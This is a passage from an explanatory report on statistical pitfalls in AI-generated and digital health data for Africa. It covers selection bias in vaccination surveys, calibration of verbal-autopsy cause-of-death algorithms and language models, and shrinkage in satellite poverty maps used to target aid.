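Equivalent random sample = f / (1 − f) ÷ ρ²

Here the records are equivalent to a survey of about 130 women. A survey that small is imprecise, but its margin of error, about 8 points either way, would at least show the ministry how uncertain the estimate was. The number of records enters the formula only through f, so a country ten times as large, with 5 million records and the same correlation, would still have the equivalent of 130 women.

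Random selection works well because it keeps ρ extremely small. In a population of 10 million, a typical random sample has a correlation of about 0.0003, roughly a sixtieth of the correlation in the example. When people choose for themselves whether to use a service, there is no reason to expect a correlation that close to zero. Meng estimated from a large election survey that willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump in 2016 had a correlation of about −0.005 with being in the data. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be as accurate as answers from about 400 voters chosen at random.

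Nobody can calculate ρ from the records alone, because they contain no one who went unrecorded. A ministry also needs an outside figure for the true average, from a source such as a household survey or a nearly complete count. This is one reason why losing the Demographic and Health Surveys would do more damage than losing their results alone.

### Vaccination surveys in the United States and India

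COVID-19 vaccination was an unusually good test of survey accuracy because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The surveys recorded people's own answers, not AI-generated data, but the largest recruited people much as a health app does.

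That survey invited Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey contacted people by text and email and got about 75,000 per round. The third, by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents per round. Ipsos recruited them by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

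By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey was overestimating the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, and the Household Pulse by 14. The small survey's estimate was 4.2 points too high, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official count also had errors, but even a 10% undercount would explain only about 6 of the 17 points.

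Part of the explanation is education. Adults who had gone no further than high school were 39% of the population but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after the survey team had weighted it by age, sex and other traits, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. That cannot be all of it, because the Household Pulse did weight its answers by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that rural residents and supporters of one party were also under-represented. (Reweighting can do better when there is a good random sample to guide it, as a later section explains.)

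One round of the Ipsos panel included about 1,000 people, only 21 of them offline, yet leaving out those 21 raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. In much of Africa, most people are offline, so leaving them out could distort estimates far more.

India is closer to African conditions. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, examined the Indian version of the Facebook survey, which had about 25,000 respondents a week. Between May and September 2021 it overestimated first-dose coverage by an average of 37 points, and a typical week's data were worth two randomly chosen people. The survey team had weighted the answers by age and sex, but the sample still looked little like the country:

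| | Weighted Facebook sample | Indian adults, 2011 census |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 34% | 48% |
| College education | 74% | 13% |
| Living in towns and cities | 75% | 31% |

Meng's identity explains why the survey's error was more than twice as large in India as in the United States, even though the correlation between responding and being vaccinated was about half as strong (0.004 against 0.008). The formula multiplies that correlation by a square root that grows as the survey reaches a smaller share of the population. The survey reached a much smaller share of Indians, so the square root was about 224 in a typical week, compared with 33 in the United States. A health chatbot with a few thousand users in a country of 50 million would have the same problem.

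Random selection did not fully correct the Indian figures. Yang and colleagues also tested a telephone survey that chose about 2,700 people a week at random, and it overestimated vaccination by an average of 14 percentage points. Only 55% of the people contacted responded, and those who did were apparently more likely to be vaccinated. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 vaccination surveys with official figures for adults under 60 and found a median error of 9.8 points. A ministry that wants to check its AI-generated data against a small survey has to spend money on finding the people who don't answer.

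### Whether wider coverage solves the problem

An obvious reply is that the gaps are temporary. Phones are getting cheaper and more clinics are going digital, so the missing people will eventually appear in the data. The identity supports this up to a point. If the correlation in the example of 10 million women stayed at 0.02 while the service grew, the error would shrink:

| Share of women recorded | Records | Error | Equivalent random sample |
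|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 4.3 points | about 130 |
| 20% | 2 million | 2.0 points | about 600 |
| 50% | 5 million | 1.0 point | 2,500 |
| 80% | 8 million | 0.5 points | 10,000 |

But the correlation need not stay the same. Suppose the service grows by signing women up in maternity wards, where new mothers are easy to find. It now has records on 26% of the women who gave birth in a facility and 11% of the others. Coverage has risen from 5% to 20%, but the records now show that 78% of women gave birth in a facility, when the true figure is still 60%. That error is about four times as large as it was at 5% coverage.

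South Africa's MomConnect, which sends health messages to pregnant women, signs them up at antenatal visits. This works well for sending messages because nurses can explain the service in person. But its data would be close to useless for estimating how many women get antenatal care, however large the program became, because women who never attend a visit aren't signed up.

Even a dataset that covers most people can mislead. If a register held 80% of 10 million women who gave birth, and the missing 20% had all given birth at home, it could show 75% of births in facilities when the true figure was 60%. If it held 98% of the women, the estimate could be wrong by little more than one percentage point at worst. A dataset therefore reliably avoids large errors of this kind only if it includes nearly everyone, as a good civil register does.

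According to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens as Smartphone Affordability and Legacy Networks*, the share of Africans without a mobile internet signal fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who had a signal but did not use it grew by nearly 20 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that most people who gained a signal did not go online, and that the share of people online rose from around 15% to somewhat under 30%.

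The share of women in sub-Saharan Africa who use mobile internet rose from 23% in 2017 to 35% in 2025, and at that pace it will reach half in about 2035. The number who don't use it also rose, from 211 million to 226 million, because the population grew. The women still offline in 2035 will probably be poorer and live in more remote places, on average, than those offline today. That would make the data a worse guide to their health, even though they will be a smaller share of the population.

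### Tracking trends with a skewed dataset

Planners often care more about whether an illness is rising than about its exact level, and skewed data can be much better at showing the trend than the level. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the American Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect sudden local rises in symptoms, and a bias that stays constant or changes slowly does not interfere with that.

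They also showed that the survey could rank states by vaccination rate. In late March 2021, when the states had similar rates, its ranking agreed poorly with the official one. Even then, it was as accurate as a ranking from a random sample of almost 4,000 people, while the survey's estimate of the national rate was only as accurate as one from a handful of people. By early May the rankings agreed strongly. For a ministry deciding which districts to help first, accurate ranking is more relevant than an accurate national rate. Their evidence on trends is weaker than it looks. They report that the survey's estimates and the official figures rose together in every state, but total vaccinations can only go up, so almost any two measures of them would rise together.

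Week-to-week changes are harder to measure, but Yang and colleagues found that the survey tracked them fairly well. In India the typical error in the weekly change was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 39 points for the level. The survey measured weekly change about as accurately as a random sample of 1,900 people would, whereas its estimate of the level was only as accurate as a random sample of two. The American survey also got the difference between men and women roughly right, at 5 points when the official figure was 7.

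Bradley and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about trends, because the surveys had exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The two findings are compatible because small weekly errors can add up. In the American data, the typical error in the weekly change was only about 0.7 points. Repeated in the same direction for 14 weeks, that comes to about 10 points, and the error in the level grew by about that much, from 5 points to nearly 16. A skewed dataset may be good enough to show whether this week is worse than last week and still be misleading about the year as a whole.

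The bias grew even though the survey may have reached the same sort of people throughout. Early on, eligibility rules largely decided who was vaccinated. Once every adult could have a dose, vaccination depended more on personal attitudes, which were probably related to whether people answered surveys. The pattern was similar in the German study, where surveys that began before July 2021 had a median error of 2.6 points and later ones were less accurate.

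AI-generated health data in Africa are also hard to interpret because the services that produce them are expanding. Suppose a chatbot used mainly in the capital opens to remote districts, where fewer women give birth in facilities. The share of facility births in its records will fall, even though no woman has changed where she gives birth. An analyst can avoid mistaking this for a real decline by following only the districts or clinics that were in the data from the start, but the trend will then describe only those early adopters.

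Trends in the data also don't reveal changes that occur only among people the data leave out. When cholera breaks out in villages with no phone signal and no digital clinic, a phone service's records may show no rise in cases for weeks. Surveillance data are most useful where people were already easiest to count.

Missing people bias some estimates more than others. In 2013 Amy Wesolowski and colleagues compared the phone records of nearly 15 million Kenyans with a national survey of phone ownership and use. Ownership differed greatly by region and income, yet estimates of how people moved around the country changed surprisingly little when the team adjusted for these differences. Such estimates can help malaria programmes work out where travellers carry the parasite. The same phone records would be poor for estimating how many children have malaria, because families without phones are also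 more likely to live where the disease is common and treatment is far away.

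## How classification errors distort national totals

An algorithm can also miscount the people who do get into the data. It may be right about most of them and still produce a badly wrong national total, because it usually reports one best guess for each person. Suppose 100 newborns died with the same recorded symptoms, 60 because they were born too early and 40 from infections. The best guess for each of them is prematurity. That guess is right 60 times, but the total shows 100 deaths from prematurity and none from infection.

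Sometimes errors cancel out. If a tool labels 50 infection deaths as prematurity and 50 prematurity deaths as infection, both totals are correct. Marston (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of verbal autopsy*, compared review by doctors with another way of assigning causes to 2,378 adult deaths. For people aged 50 and over, the methods disagreed on the broad cause of more than 30% of deaths, yet they gave similar shares of deaths from each cause for the population as a whole, though both could still be wrong in the same way. For newborn deaths, measured errors are much more lopsided.

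### Verbal autopsy

In a verbal autopsy, a trained interviewer asks the person who cared for the deceased, usually the mother if a child died, about the symptoms and events of the final illness. WHO publishes a standard questionnaire. Doctors can read the answers and decide on a cause, but this takes time and money, so many large programmes use an algorithm instead. *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* (Fiksel, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) reports that verbal autopsy is the main source of information on causes for 90% of child deaths worldwide.

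Three algorithms are widely used, and none is a language model. InterVA and InSilicoVA estimate the most probable cause of death from the reported symptoms. EAVA uses a set of medical rules. It checks causes in a fixed order and assigns the first whose criteria the answers meet.

Mozambique uses verbal autopsy in a national programme called Countrywide Mortality Surveillance for Action (COMSA). Local workers record pregnancies and deaths in 700 clusters of about 300 households each, then interview the families. The clusters are a representative sample of the country, so COMSA largely avoids the problem of missing people. Its figures can still be wrong if the algorithms mislabel the causes of death.

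### Checking the algorithms against tissue samples

To find out how often an algorithm is wrong, researchers need deaths whose causes they know from better evidence. The Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance network (CHAMPS) collects such evidence in parts of Africa and South Asia. Its staff take small needle samples from a child's organs, normally within 24 hours of death, and test them for infections and signs of disease. A panel of specialists then decides on the causes.

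*Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the panels' conclusions with the three algorithms' results for 1,379 deaths in the first 28 days of life and 1,080 deaths between one month and five years. The deaths were from Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mali, Mozambique, Sierra Leone and South Africa. The paper estimated a set of error rates for each country and an eighth set for everywhere else.

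An algorithm's sensitivity for a cause is the share of deaths from that cause that it labels correctly. For newborns, sensitivity across algorithms was 62–85% for prematurity but only 12–22% for sepsis, meningitis and related infections. Every algorithm labelled more of these infection deaths as prematurity (31–44%) than as infection.

### Intrinsic accuracy and pull

Part of the reason is the order of EAVA's rules. Of the 61 newborn deaths from infection that Pramanik and colleagues examined, 37 met EAVA's criteria for sepsis, but EAVA assigned sepsis to only two. The other 35 also met the criteria for a cause higher on EAVA's list: 13 for prematurity, 12 for pneumonia, eight for birth complications and two for congenital malformations.

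Missing interview answers can also cause misclassification. To diagnose a lack of oxygen at birth, EAVA needs to know how many minutes passed before the baby first cried. This answer was missing for 7 of the 20 deaths from birth complications that EAVA labelled as prematurity in Kenya, and for 11 of 17 in South Africa. A skipped question can therefore cause a death to be counted under the wrong cause in national totals.

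Pramanik and colleagues describe such patterns with two quantities. Intrinsic accuracy is the chance that the algorithm recognises a cause from its distinctive symptoms. Pull is the chance that it chooses a particular label when it fails to recognise the true cause, whatever that cause is. In the simplest version of their model

Share of deaths from cause i labelled correctly = aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × ρᵢ

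Share of deaths from cause i labelled as cause j = (1 − aᵢ) × ρⱼ

- aᵢ is the intrinsic accuracy for cause i.
- ρᵢ and ρⱼ are the pulls towards labels i and j. The pulls towards all the labels add up to 1.

The first formula has two parts because the algorithm can label a death correctly either by recognising the cause or by guessing it. Suppose a tool assigns each death to one of two causes, infection or prematurity. It recognises 20% of the deaths from each cause, and otherwise guesses prematurity 87.5% of the time and infection 12.5%. It labels 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 90% of prematurity deaths correctly, but only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% of infection deaths. The tool recognises both causes equally well, and looks excellent at diagnosing prematurity only because it guesses prematurity so often.

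With six causes of newborn death, an unbiased algorithm would have a pull of one-sixth towards each. Pramanik and colleagues found that InSilicoVA has a stronger pull towards prematurity, InterVA towards prematurity and birth complications, and EAVA towards pneumonia. The simple model requires estimating only 11 numbers, while estimating every possible error separately would require 30. This helps because each country has few deaths with tissue samples. The full model departs from the simple one where there are enough data to justify it.

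### The calibration equation

If the error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards from the algorithm's totals to the true ones. This is calibration, and it starts from the equation

q = Φᵀp

- q is the list of observed shares, meaning the share of deaths the algorithm assigns to each cause.
- p is the list of true shares.
- Φ is the error matrix. Each row stands for a true cause, and the numbers in the row show how the algorithm divides deaths from that cause among the labels.
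- ᵀ means that the matrix is transposed, with its rows turned into columns, so that the multiplication adds up everything that ends up under each label.

The invented tool labels 30% of infection deaths as infection, and also 10% of prematurity deaths. If p is now the true share of infection deaths, then

Observed infection share = 0.30 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p)

Suppose the tool labels 20% of a country's newborn deaths as infection. Then the true share is p = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 50%. Of 1,000 deaths, 500 were from infection, and the tool labelled 150 of them correctly. It also labelled 50 of the 500 prematurity deaths as infection, for a total of 200. The tool classified 600 of the 1,000 deaths correctly, but its total for infection was less than half the true number.

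The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the tool's sensitivity for infection is 30%. The table shows how the answer changes at other sensitivities if the other numbers stay the same.

| Infection deaths labelled correctly | True infection share |
|---|---|
| 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 15% | 200%, which is impossible |

Interviewing more families would not solve this. With 1,000 deaths, chance alone puts a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on the observed 20%, and calibration multiplies that by five, to about 12 points on the calibrated 50%. Interviewing 100,000 families would shrink the 12 points to about 1, but the ministry would still be unsure of the tool's sensitivity. If researchers had estimated the 30% sensitivity from 100 infection deaths with tissue samples, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%, and the true infection share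 anywhere from about 35% to 91%.

Calibration works best when the tool's labels depend strongly on the true cause of death, even if they are often wrong. If a tool labelled 10% of deaths from every cause as infection, that share would stay at 10% however common infection was, and the equation would have no unique solution. The free software described in *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) by default leaves a label uncalibrated if the algorithm's rate of using it varies by less than 10 percentage points across true causes.

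The software also avoids impossible answers. Solving the equation directly for six or more causes can give shares below zero or above 100%, as Fiksel and colleagues warn. Their method and its successors use a Bayesian model that considers only shares adding up to 100% and accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. The calibrated figures therefore have wider margins than the raw ones, whose margins are narrow only because they are calculated as if the algorithm never made a mistake.

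The same equation can correct totals for any label that software assigns, not just causes of death from verbal autopsy. For example, it works for signs of tuberculosis on a chest X-ray. It corrects only the totals, though, and does not show which individual labels were wrong.

### Mozambique before and after calibration

Pramanik and colleagues applied their error rates for Mozambique to 1,192 newborn deaths that COMSA recorded between 2018 and 2023. They combined the results of the three algorithms.

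| Cause of newborn death | Raw share | Calibrated share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, meningitis and related infections | 26% | 58% | 47–68% |
| Prematurity | 29% | 12% | 6–18% |
| Birth complications | 25% | 13% | 6–22% |

In the raw figures, the three causes are about equally common, with prematurity slightly ahead. After calibration, infection accounts for more than half of all newborn deaths. If a ministry divided $10 million for newborn survival in proportion to deaths, calibration would raise the amount for infection from $2.6 million to $5.8 million and reduce the amount for prematurity from $2.9 million to $1.2 million. The ministry would buy more antibiotics and infection control, and less equipment to keep small babies warm and breathing.

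A real budget should not follow the shares this closely, because some deaths are much cheaper to prevent than others. But the shares do influence priorities, and older figures for Mozambique supported the opposite priorities. In *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*, Gilbert, Fiksel and colleagues (2023) put prematurity at 10% of newborn deaths after calibration. A 2007 national survey had put it at 35%, and a later international estimate at 48%. Neither source corrected for misclassification, although they also covered different periods and used different methods from the new study.

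For older children the changes were smaller but still relevant to spending. In Fiksel and colleagues' analysis of 1,589 deaths, malaria's share rose from 14% to 27% after correction, while pneumonia's fell from 19% to below 10%. Both shares moved in the same directions in the more recent analysis by Pramanik and colleagues, but the margins of error were wide enough to include most of the raw shares.

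Nobody can check the calibrated shares for Mozambique directly, because the true shares are unknown. Fiksel and colleagues showed that calibrated shares fit the COMSA and CHAMPS data together much better than raw shares do. This is good evidence against the raw shares if the CHAMPS error rates apply to COMSA's interviews, but the test cannot show whether they do. The results also varied by algorithm. When Pramanik and colleagues calibrated InterVA alone, they did not find the fall in prematurity. Gilbert and colleagues advise governments to look for confirmation before moving money, for example in health facilities' records of deaths and of demand for care, which seems right for a correction this large.

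### Borrowing error rates from another country

Most countries have no tissue samples, so they have to use error rates from countries that do. A reasonable argument for this is that meningitis causes much the same symptoms everywhere, so an algorithm that works from symptoms should make similar mistakes everywhere. Early versions of the method pooled data from all the CHAMPS countries on this assumption.

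The assumption can fail badly. In the CHAMPS data, EAVA's sensitivity for newborn infection was 31% in Kenya and 6% in South Africa. If EAVA labeled 5% of a country's newborn deaths as infection, and wrongly gave that label to 2% of newborn deaths from other causes, the calibrated infection share would be about 10% using Kenya's sensitivity and 75% using South Africa's.

Some of the difference is related to where babies die. Many of the South African newborns had caught infections in intensive care, and a parent's account of such an illness may not match the usual symptoms. Fiksel and colleagues therefore left these deaths out of their analysis of Mozambique. Pramanik and colleagues kept them but allowed error rates to differ between countries. Compared with pooled rates, this brought the model 34–38% closer to the observed error rates for newborns and 13–24% closer for older children. Some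 of that improvement was expected, since a more flexible model usually fits its own data better.

For a country outside CHAMPS, the software starts from the average error rates across the seven CHAMPS countries and widens the margins according to how much those countries differ. This is a sensible approach, but seven countries are a small sample for judging how different an eighth might be.

*VA-Calibration* includes an example with 299 newborn deaths from an Indian study. Doctors had assigned the causes from interviews, but no error rates had been measured for doctors, so the example uses EAVA's on the grounds that the two methods are similar. The error rates therefore came from other countries and a different method. Calibration raised the number of deaths attributed to prematurity from 139 to 153 and cut the number attributed to pneumonia from 38 to 16. In an Ethiopian study in the same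 example, half of the 190 deaths were in the category "other", which the software does not calibrate.

These choices will affect national and regional estimates of why children under five die. According to *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023), which introduced the model, researchers will use the error rates in the next set of these estimates, which track progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

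Even error rates measured in the right country may not apply to the deaths being counted. Most of the deaths that COMSA registers happen outside hospitals, but only about 12–13% of the deaths with tissue samples happened in the community, according to Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model*. A mother whose baby died in hospital may be able to tell the interviewer what illness a doctor named, while a mother whose baby died at home can describe only what she saw. If the algorithms do worse on deaths at home, the CHAMPS error rates are too low for much of Mozambique. Error rates can also change over time, as diseases become rarer or interviewers get better training.

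### How good the reference diagnoses are

Calibration treats the CHAMPS panels' conclusions as the truth. Tissue sampling agrees with a full autopsy in about 75% of cases, according to Fiksel and colleagues, while a review cited by Carshon-Marsh and colleagues gives a range of 68–90%. Some of the algorithms' apparent errors may therefore be the panels' errors. The panels also use the verbal autopsy interview as evidence, which could make the algorithms look more accurate than they are, since both rely on the same family's account.

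The deaths with tissue samples are not a random selection either. *Causes of Death Among Stillbirths and Children Aged <5 Years* (Madewell, Dangor and colleagues, 2026) reports that CHAMPS identified 18,784 eligible deaths and stillbirths between 2016 and 2024. Families agreed to take part in 83% of cases, but staff took tissue samples in only half, and panels had reached a conclusion on 8,500. Calibration requires the algorithms to make the same kinds of mistakes on the deaths that CHAMPS missed as on these, even though the mix of causes doesn't have to match the country's.

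A more basic difficulty is that many children die of several conditions at once. Madewell and colleagues found two or more conditions in the chain of events leading to 44% of newborn deaths and 68% of deaths among older children. A baby born at 30 weeks may die of sepsis that a full-term baby would have survived. If the panel names infection as the main cause and the algorithm selects prematurity, this counts as an error in calibration, although both answers are partly right.

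Gilbert and colleagues tested whether assigning each death a single cause explains the result for Mozambique. Of 93 newborn deaths that the panels had attributed mainly to infection, 26 also had prematurity as the immediate cause. They split such deaths equally between the two causes and calibrated again. In the new estimates, infection still caused 62% of newborn deaths and prematurity 10%, almost the same as before. The shift towards infection is therefore not just a result of forcing each death into one category. The overlap still matters for spending, because infection control in a ward for premature babies prevents deaths in both categories. If a ministry cut care for premature babies because of the calibrated figures, more of these babies might die of infections.

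### Large language models

Language models can read the family's account of a death as well as the questionnaire answers. In tests so far, they have usually identified the causes of individual deaths better than the older algorithms, but their totals for each cause have not always improved as much.

These studies score totals with a measure called cause-specific mortality fraction accuracy:

Accuracy = 1 − (sum of the differences between estimated and true shares) / (2 × (1 − smallest true share))

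The score is 1 if every share is correct and 0 if the shares are as wrong as they can be. The hypothetical tool that attributed 20% of deaths to infection, when the true share was 50%, would score 0.4, even though it labelled 60% of the deaths correctly.

In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the interviews about 11,978 deaths in Mexico, Tanzania, the Philippines and India. It named the correct cause for 49% of adults, 51% of children and 54% of newborns, which was 5–10 percentage points better than older methods. For adults' totals, GPT-5's average score was only slightly higher than an older statistical model's (0.73 compared with 0.71), and the older model did better at three of the six sites.

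The team then adjusted GPT-5's predictions so that its totals matched the known causes at the other five sites, a simpler form of calibration than the one used in Mozambique. The average score rose to 0.77. But on the Tanzanian island of Pemba, where GPT-5 had already done worst, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.53, another example of the risk of borrowing a correction from other sites.

GPT-5 also did better when the interviewer had written more. It identified the correct cause for 49% of deaths with accounts under 250 characters and 63% of those with accounts over 1,000. If one province trains its interviewers to write longer accounts, its recorded causes of death may change even though people are dying of the same things.

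The most impressive result comes from Sierra Leone, where *Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 6,939 deaths from a national survey. GPT-5's totals scored 0.90, while the other four models scored between 0.74 and 0.79. One of those four, GPT-4, was much better than InterVA and InSilicoVA at classifying individual deaths but about the same on totals.

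However, Wen and colleagues measured agreement with doctors who had worked from the same interviews. They also used only the deaths on which two doctors had agreed from the start, about 58% of the total, which excluded the harder cases where a model might help most. When the team reran the GPT models on identical records, the models did not always give the same cause of death.

Carshon-Marsh and colleagues made the stricter comparison, using CHAMPS tissue samples from six African countries. For children between one month and five years, GPT-4o's totals scored 0.36, compared with 0.07 for InSilicoVA and 0.08 for InterVA. InSilicoVA had scored at least 0.74 when compared with doctors in Sierra Leone. The two studies covered different ages and grouped causes differently, but a gap this large suggests that agreement with doctors is a poor substitute for biological evidence. GPT-4o may have been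 at a disadvantage because CHAMPS had not supplied the families' own accounts, so the team generated stories from the questionnaire answers.

The malaria results show how a tool can be less reliable than another on individual cases but give a better total. Malaria had killed 130 of the children. GPT-4o found 60 of these deaths, but only 37% of its malaria labels were correct, so it applied the label about 160 times. InterVA's malaria labels were more reliable, with 52% correct, but it found only 30 of the deaths and applied the label about 58 times. GPT-4o would have given a health ministry a fairly good malaria total, because its false alarms roughly made up for the deaths it missed. InterVA's total would have been less than half the true number. GPT-4o's total might be less accurate in a country with little malaria, where there would be fewer malaria deaths to miss but just as many chances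 for false alarms.

Newer models will probably do better on individual deaths, but the interview lacks some of the information they need. A mother can describe a fever and fast breathing, but often no description would let a doctor or a model distinguish malaria from pneumonia. Pramanik and colleagues expect language models to keep making systematic errors on this kind of task. Their published error rates cover only EAVA, InSilicoVA and InterVA, so a ministry that switched to a language model would have to measure its errors before calibrating the totals, and might have to measure them again after each update.

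Developers are also building tools that help people decide on a cause of death. One of them, CODA, will suggest a cause with a confidence level and leave the decision to a person, according to *AI tool targets death data gaps in poor regions*. Its developers planned limited trials in South Africa and Bangladesh. Both countries have CHAMPS sites, so researchers could check the causes people choose with CODA's help against tissue samples and measure how often those choices are wrong.

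## Estimates for places where nobody was measured

A verbal autopsy at least starts from a real death, but health ministries also need figures for districts that no survey team has visited and where few clinics keep digital records. AI can supply these figures by predicting values for those districts, generating records of invented people, or answering survey questions in people's place.

### How a model fills in a map

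Most estimates for unsurveyed places, like the stunting maps described earlier, come from a model that links survey results to information available everywhere, such as satellite images, roads and climate. If surveyed villages with metal roofs and a paved road tend to be richer than those with thatch and footpaths, the model will predict more wealth for any unsurveyed village with metal roofs and a paved road.

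Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, built a recent example called Tempov. They first trained it without any wealth data, on three million pairs of satellite images of about 250,000 settlements. Each pair showed the same place in different seasons of one year, and the model was trained to represent both images similarly so that seasonal changes, such as fields turning green after rain, would not be mistaken for changes in wealth. They then trained it on household surveys, mostly from the DHS programme, using a score for each surveyed village or neighbourhood based on housing and possessions. The final version used surveys from 34 African countries to estimate wealth in 2015 and 2025 for every six-by-six-kilometre square on the continent.

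Tempov's predictions had an R² of 0.63 on surveyed places held back from training. R² is 1 if predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than giving every place the average. When the team left a country's surveys out entirely, the model still ranked its places about as well but estimated their absolute wealth less reliably.

*Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data* (2025) used numerical summaries of satellite images and other data to predict what health facilities in Malawi reported. The predictions were good for several indicators, but R² was close to zero for tuberculosis and malnutrition. Limited data may be the reason, according to the study. Another possible reason is that malnutrition differs mostly between households in the same village, which an image of the village would not show. A later paper, *AlphaEarth Satellite Embeddings for Modelling Climate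 Sensitive Diseases Towards Global Health Resilience* (2026), applies similar summaries to malaria in Nigeria, respiratory infections in children in 11 countries and undernutrition in 35.

### Why the worst-off places look better than they are

Suppose survey teams have visited 100 villages that look identical from above. In 80 of them, 30% of children are stunted, and in the other 20, 50% are. The model has no information that distinguishes the villages, so it gives them all the same estimate. Developers usually train such models to minimize the average squared error, which here means predicting the average, 34%. That prediction has an average squared error of 64, compared with 80 for a prediction of 30% and 320 for a prediction of 50%. The model therefore overstates stunting by 4 percentage points in the 80 better-off villages and understates it by 16 points in the 20 that need help most.

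A correctly trained model behaves this way. It also happens, to a lesser degree, whenever the images show only part of the difference between places. The less they show, the closer the predictions stay to the average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe shrinkage with a straight line:

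Predicted value = k × true value + m, plus random error

- k is the share of the true differences between places that survives in the predictions. It is 1 if there is no shrinkage.
- m is a constant that pulls low values up.

One study trained a model to predict a wealth index from 0 to 100, using satellite images of about 69,000 DHS survey clusters (villages or neighbourhoods, with 20–30 households interviewed in each) in 30 African countries. On clusters held back from training, R² was between 0.74 and 0.76, which is good for this field, but the map still showed only 79% of the true differences between places (k = 0.79). If the average score were 30, the intercept m would be 6.3, so a village with a true score of 10 would appear on the map at about 14, and a town at 60 would appear at about 54. In theory, k equals R² for a model that minimises squared error perfectly, so less accurate maps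 should shrink the differences more. A map with Tempov's R² might show a little under two-thirds of them.

Once k and m are known, the correction is simple:

Corrected value = (predicted value − m) / k

This moves the village from 14.2 back to 10. Pettersson and colleagues also tested a more elaborate correction, which adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. For averages of districts or similar areas, it raised k from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the typical error from 2.67 points to 2.39. In areas with at least 100 clusters, k rose to 0.99, so almost no shrinkage remained. An older method penalises the model during training for bias about the rich or the poor. It also raised k to 0.99 (for individual clusters), but R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, which means larger errors for individual places.

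These corrections use values of k and m estimated from surveyed places that the model did not train on. A country with no recent survey has to borrow these values from elsewhere. Borrowing error rates for verbal autopsy has the same weakness. The corrections also cannot distinguish between places with the same prediction. In the example of the 100 villages, all of them would still get the same number, and the ministry would still not know which 20 have the most stunting.

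### Who would receive aid

Governments have already used satellite-based poverty maps to decide where to send aid, including in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, 2023) tested how well such maps could be used to target aid. They used surveys from ten countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. In each country they trained a model on three-quarters of the surveyed areas and predicted wealth in the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. They then simulated a programme for the poorest 20% of areas.

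The maps correctly identified between 54% and 71% of the areas that should have been in the programme, depending on the country. A programme that used them to choose 200 of 1,000 areas would miss between 58 and 92 of the 200 poorest and help the same number of less poor areas instead. Some of these apparent mistakes may come from errors in the survey data used to check the maps. A few dozen households give only a rough estimate of a village's wealth, and the DHS shifts the published locations by up to two kilometres in towns and five in the countryside to protect privacy.

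Much of the maps' accuracy came from telling towns from countryside. Across whole countries, the rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth (1 is a perfect ordering) was 0.71–0.83. Among urban areas alone it was 0.51–0.74, and among rural areas 0.40–0.82. In Nigeria, ranking areas by how urban they looked from space gave a correlation with wealth of 0.72, not far below the 0.83 of the model trained to predict wealth. A ministry that ran a programme only in towns would therefore rely on the maps where they are weaker. In simulations of such programmes, the maps identified 46–65% of the poorest fifth of urban areas.

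Shrinkage also shifted some aid from rural areas to less poor urban ones, because it makes rural areas look richer than they are and urban areas look poorer.

| | Kenya | Nigeria | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the wealth map | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Rural share of chosen areas, using the survey | 90.9% | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Rural share of chosen areas, using the map | 87.6% | 90.7% | 93.6% |

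The shift was in the opposite direction in the Philippines, probably because the map missed poor urban neighbourhoods, where dense building looks like wealth. These shifts of two or three percentage points are small compared with the number of areas wrongly chosen, so even when the countryside gets the right share of aid, the aid can go to the wrong villages.

Aiken and colleagues could remove most of the shift by setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas, but only when they knew which areas were urban. When they had to guess that from satellite images too, the correction did not help. Another method, which adjusts the average prediction for each group, can make the shift worse in countries like the Philippines by moving even more aid to rural areas.

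Newer models may lead to better choices. Tempov's R² averaged 0.66 across Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, but that is only slightly higher than the simpler 2023 model's R² in Nigeria, which came from a different survey.

### Synthetic records

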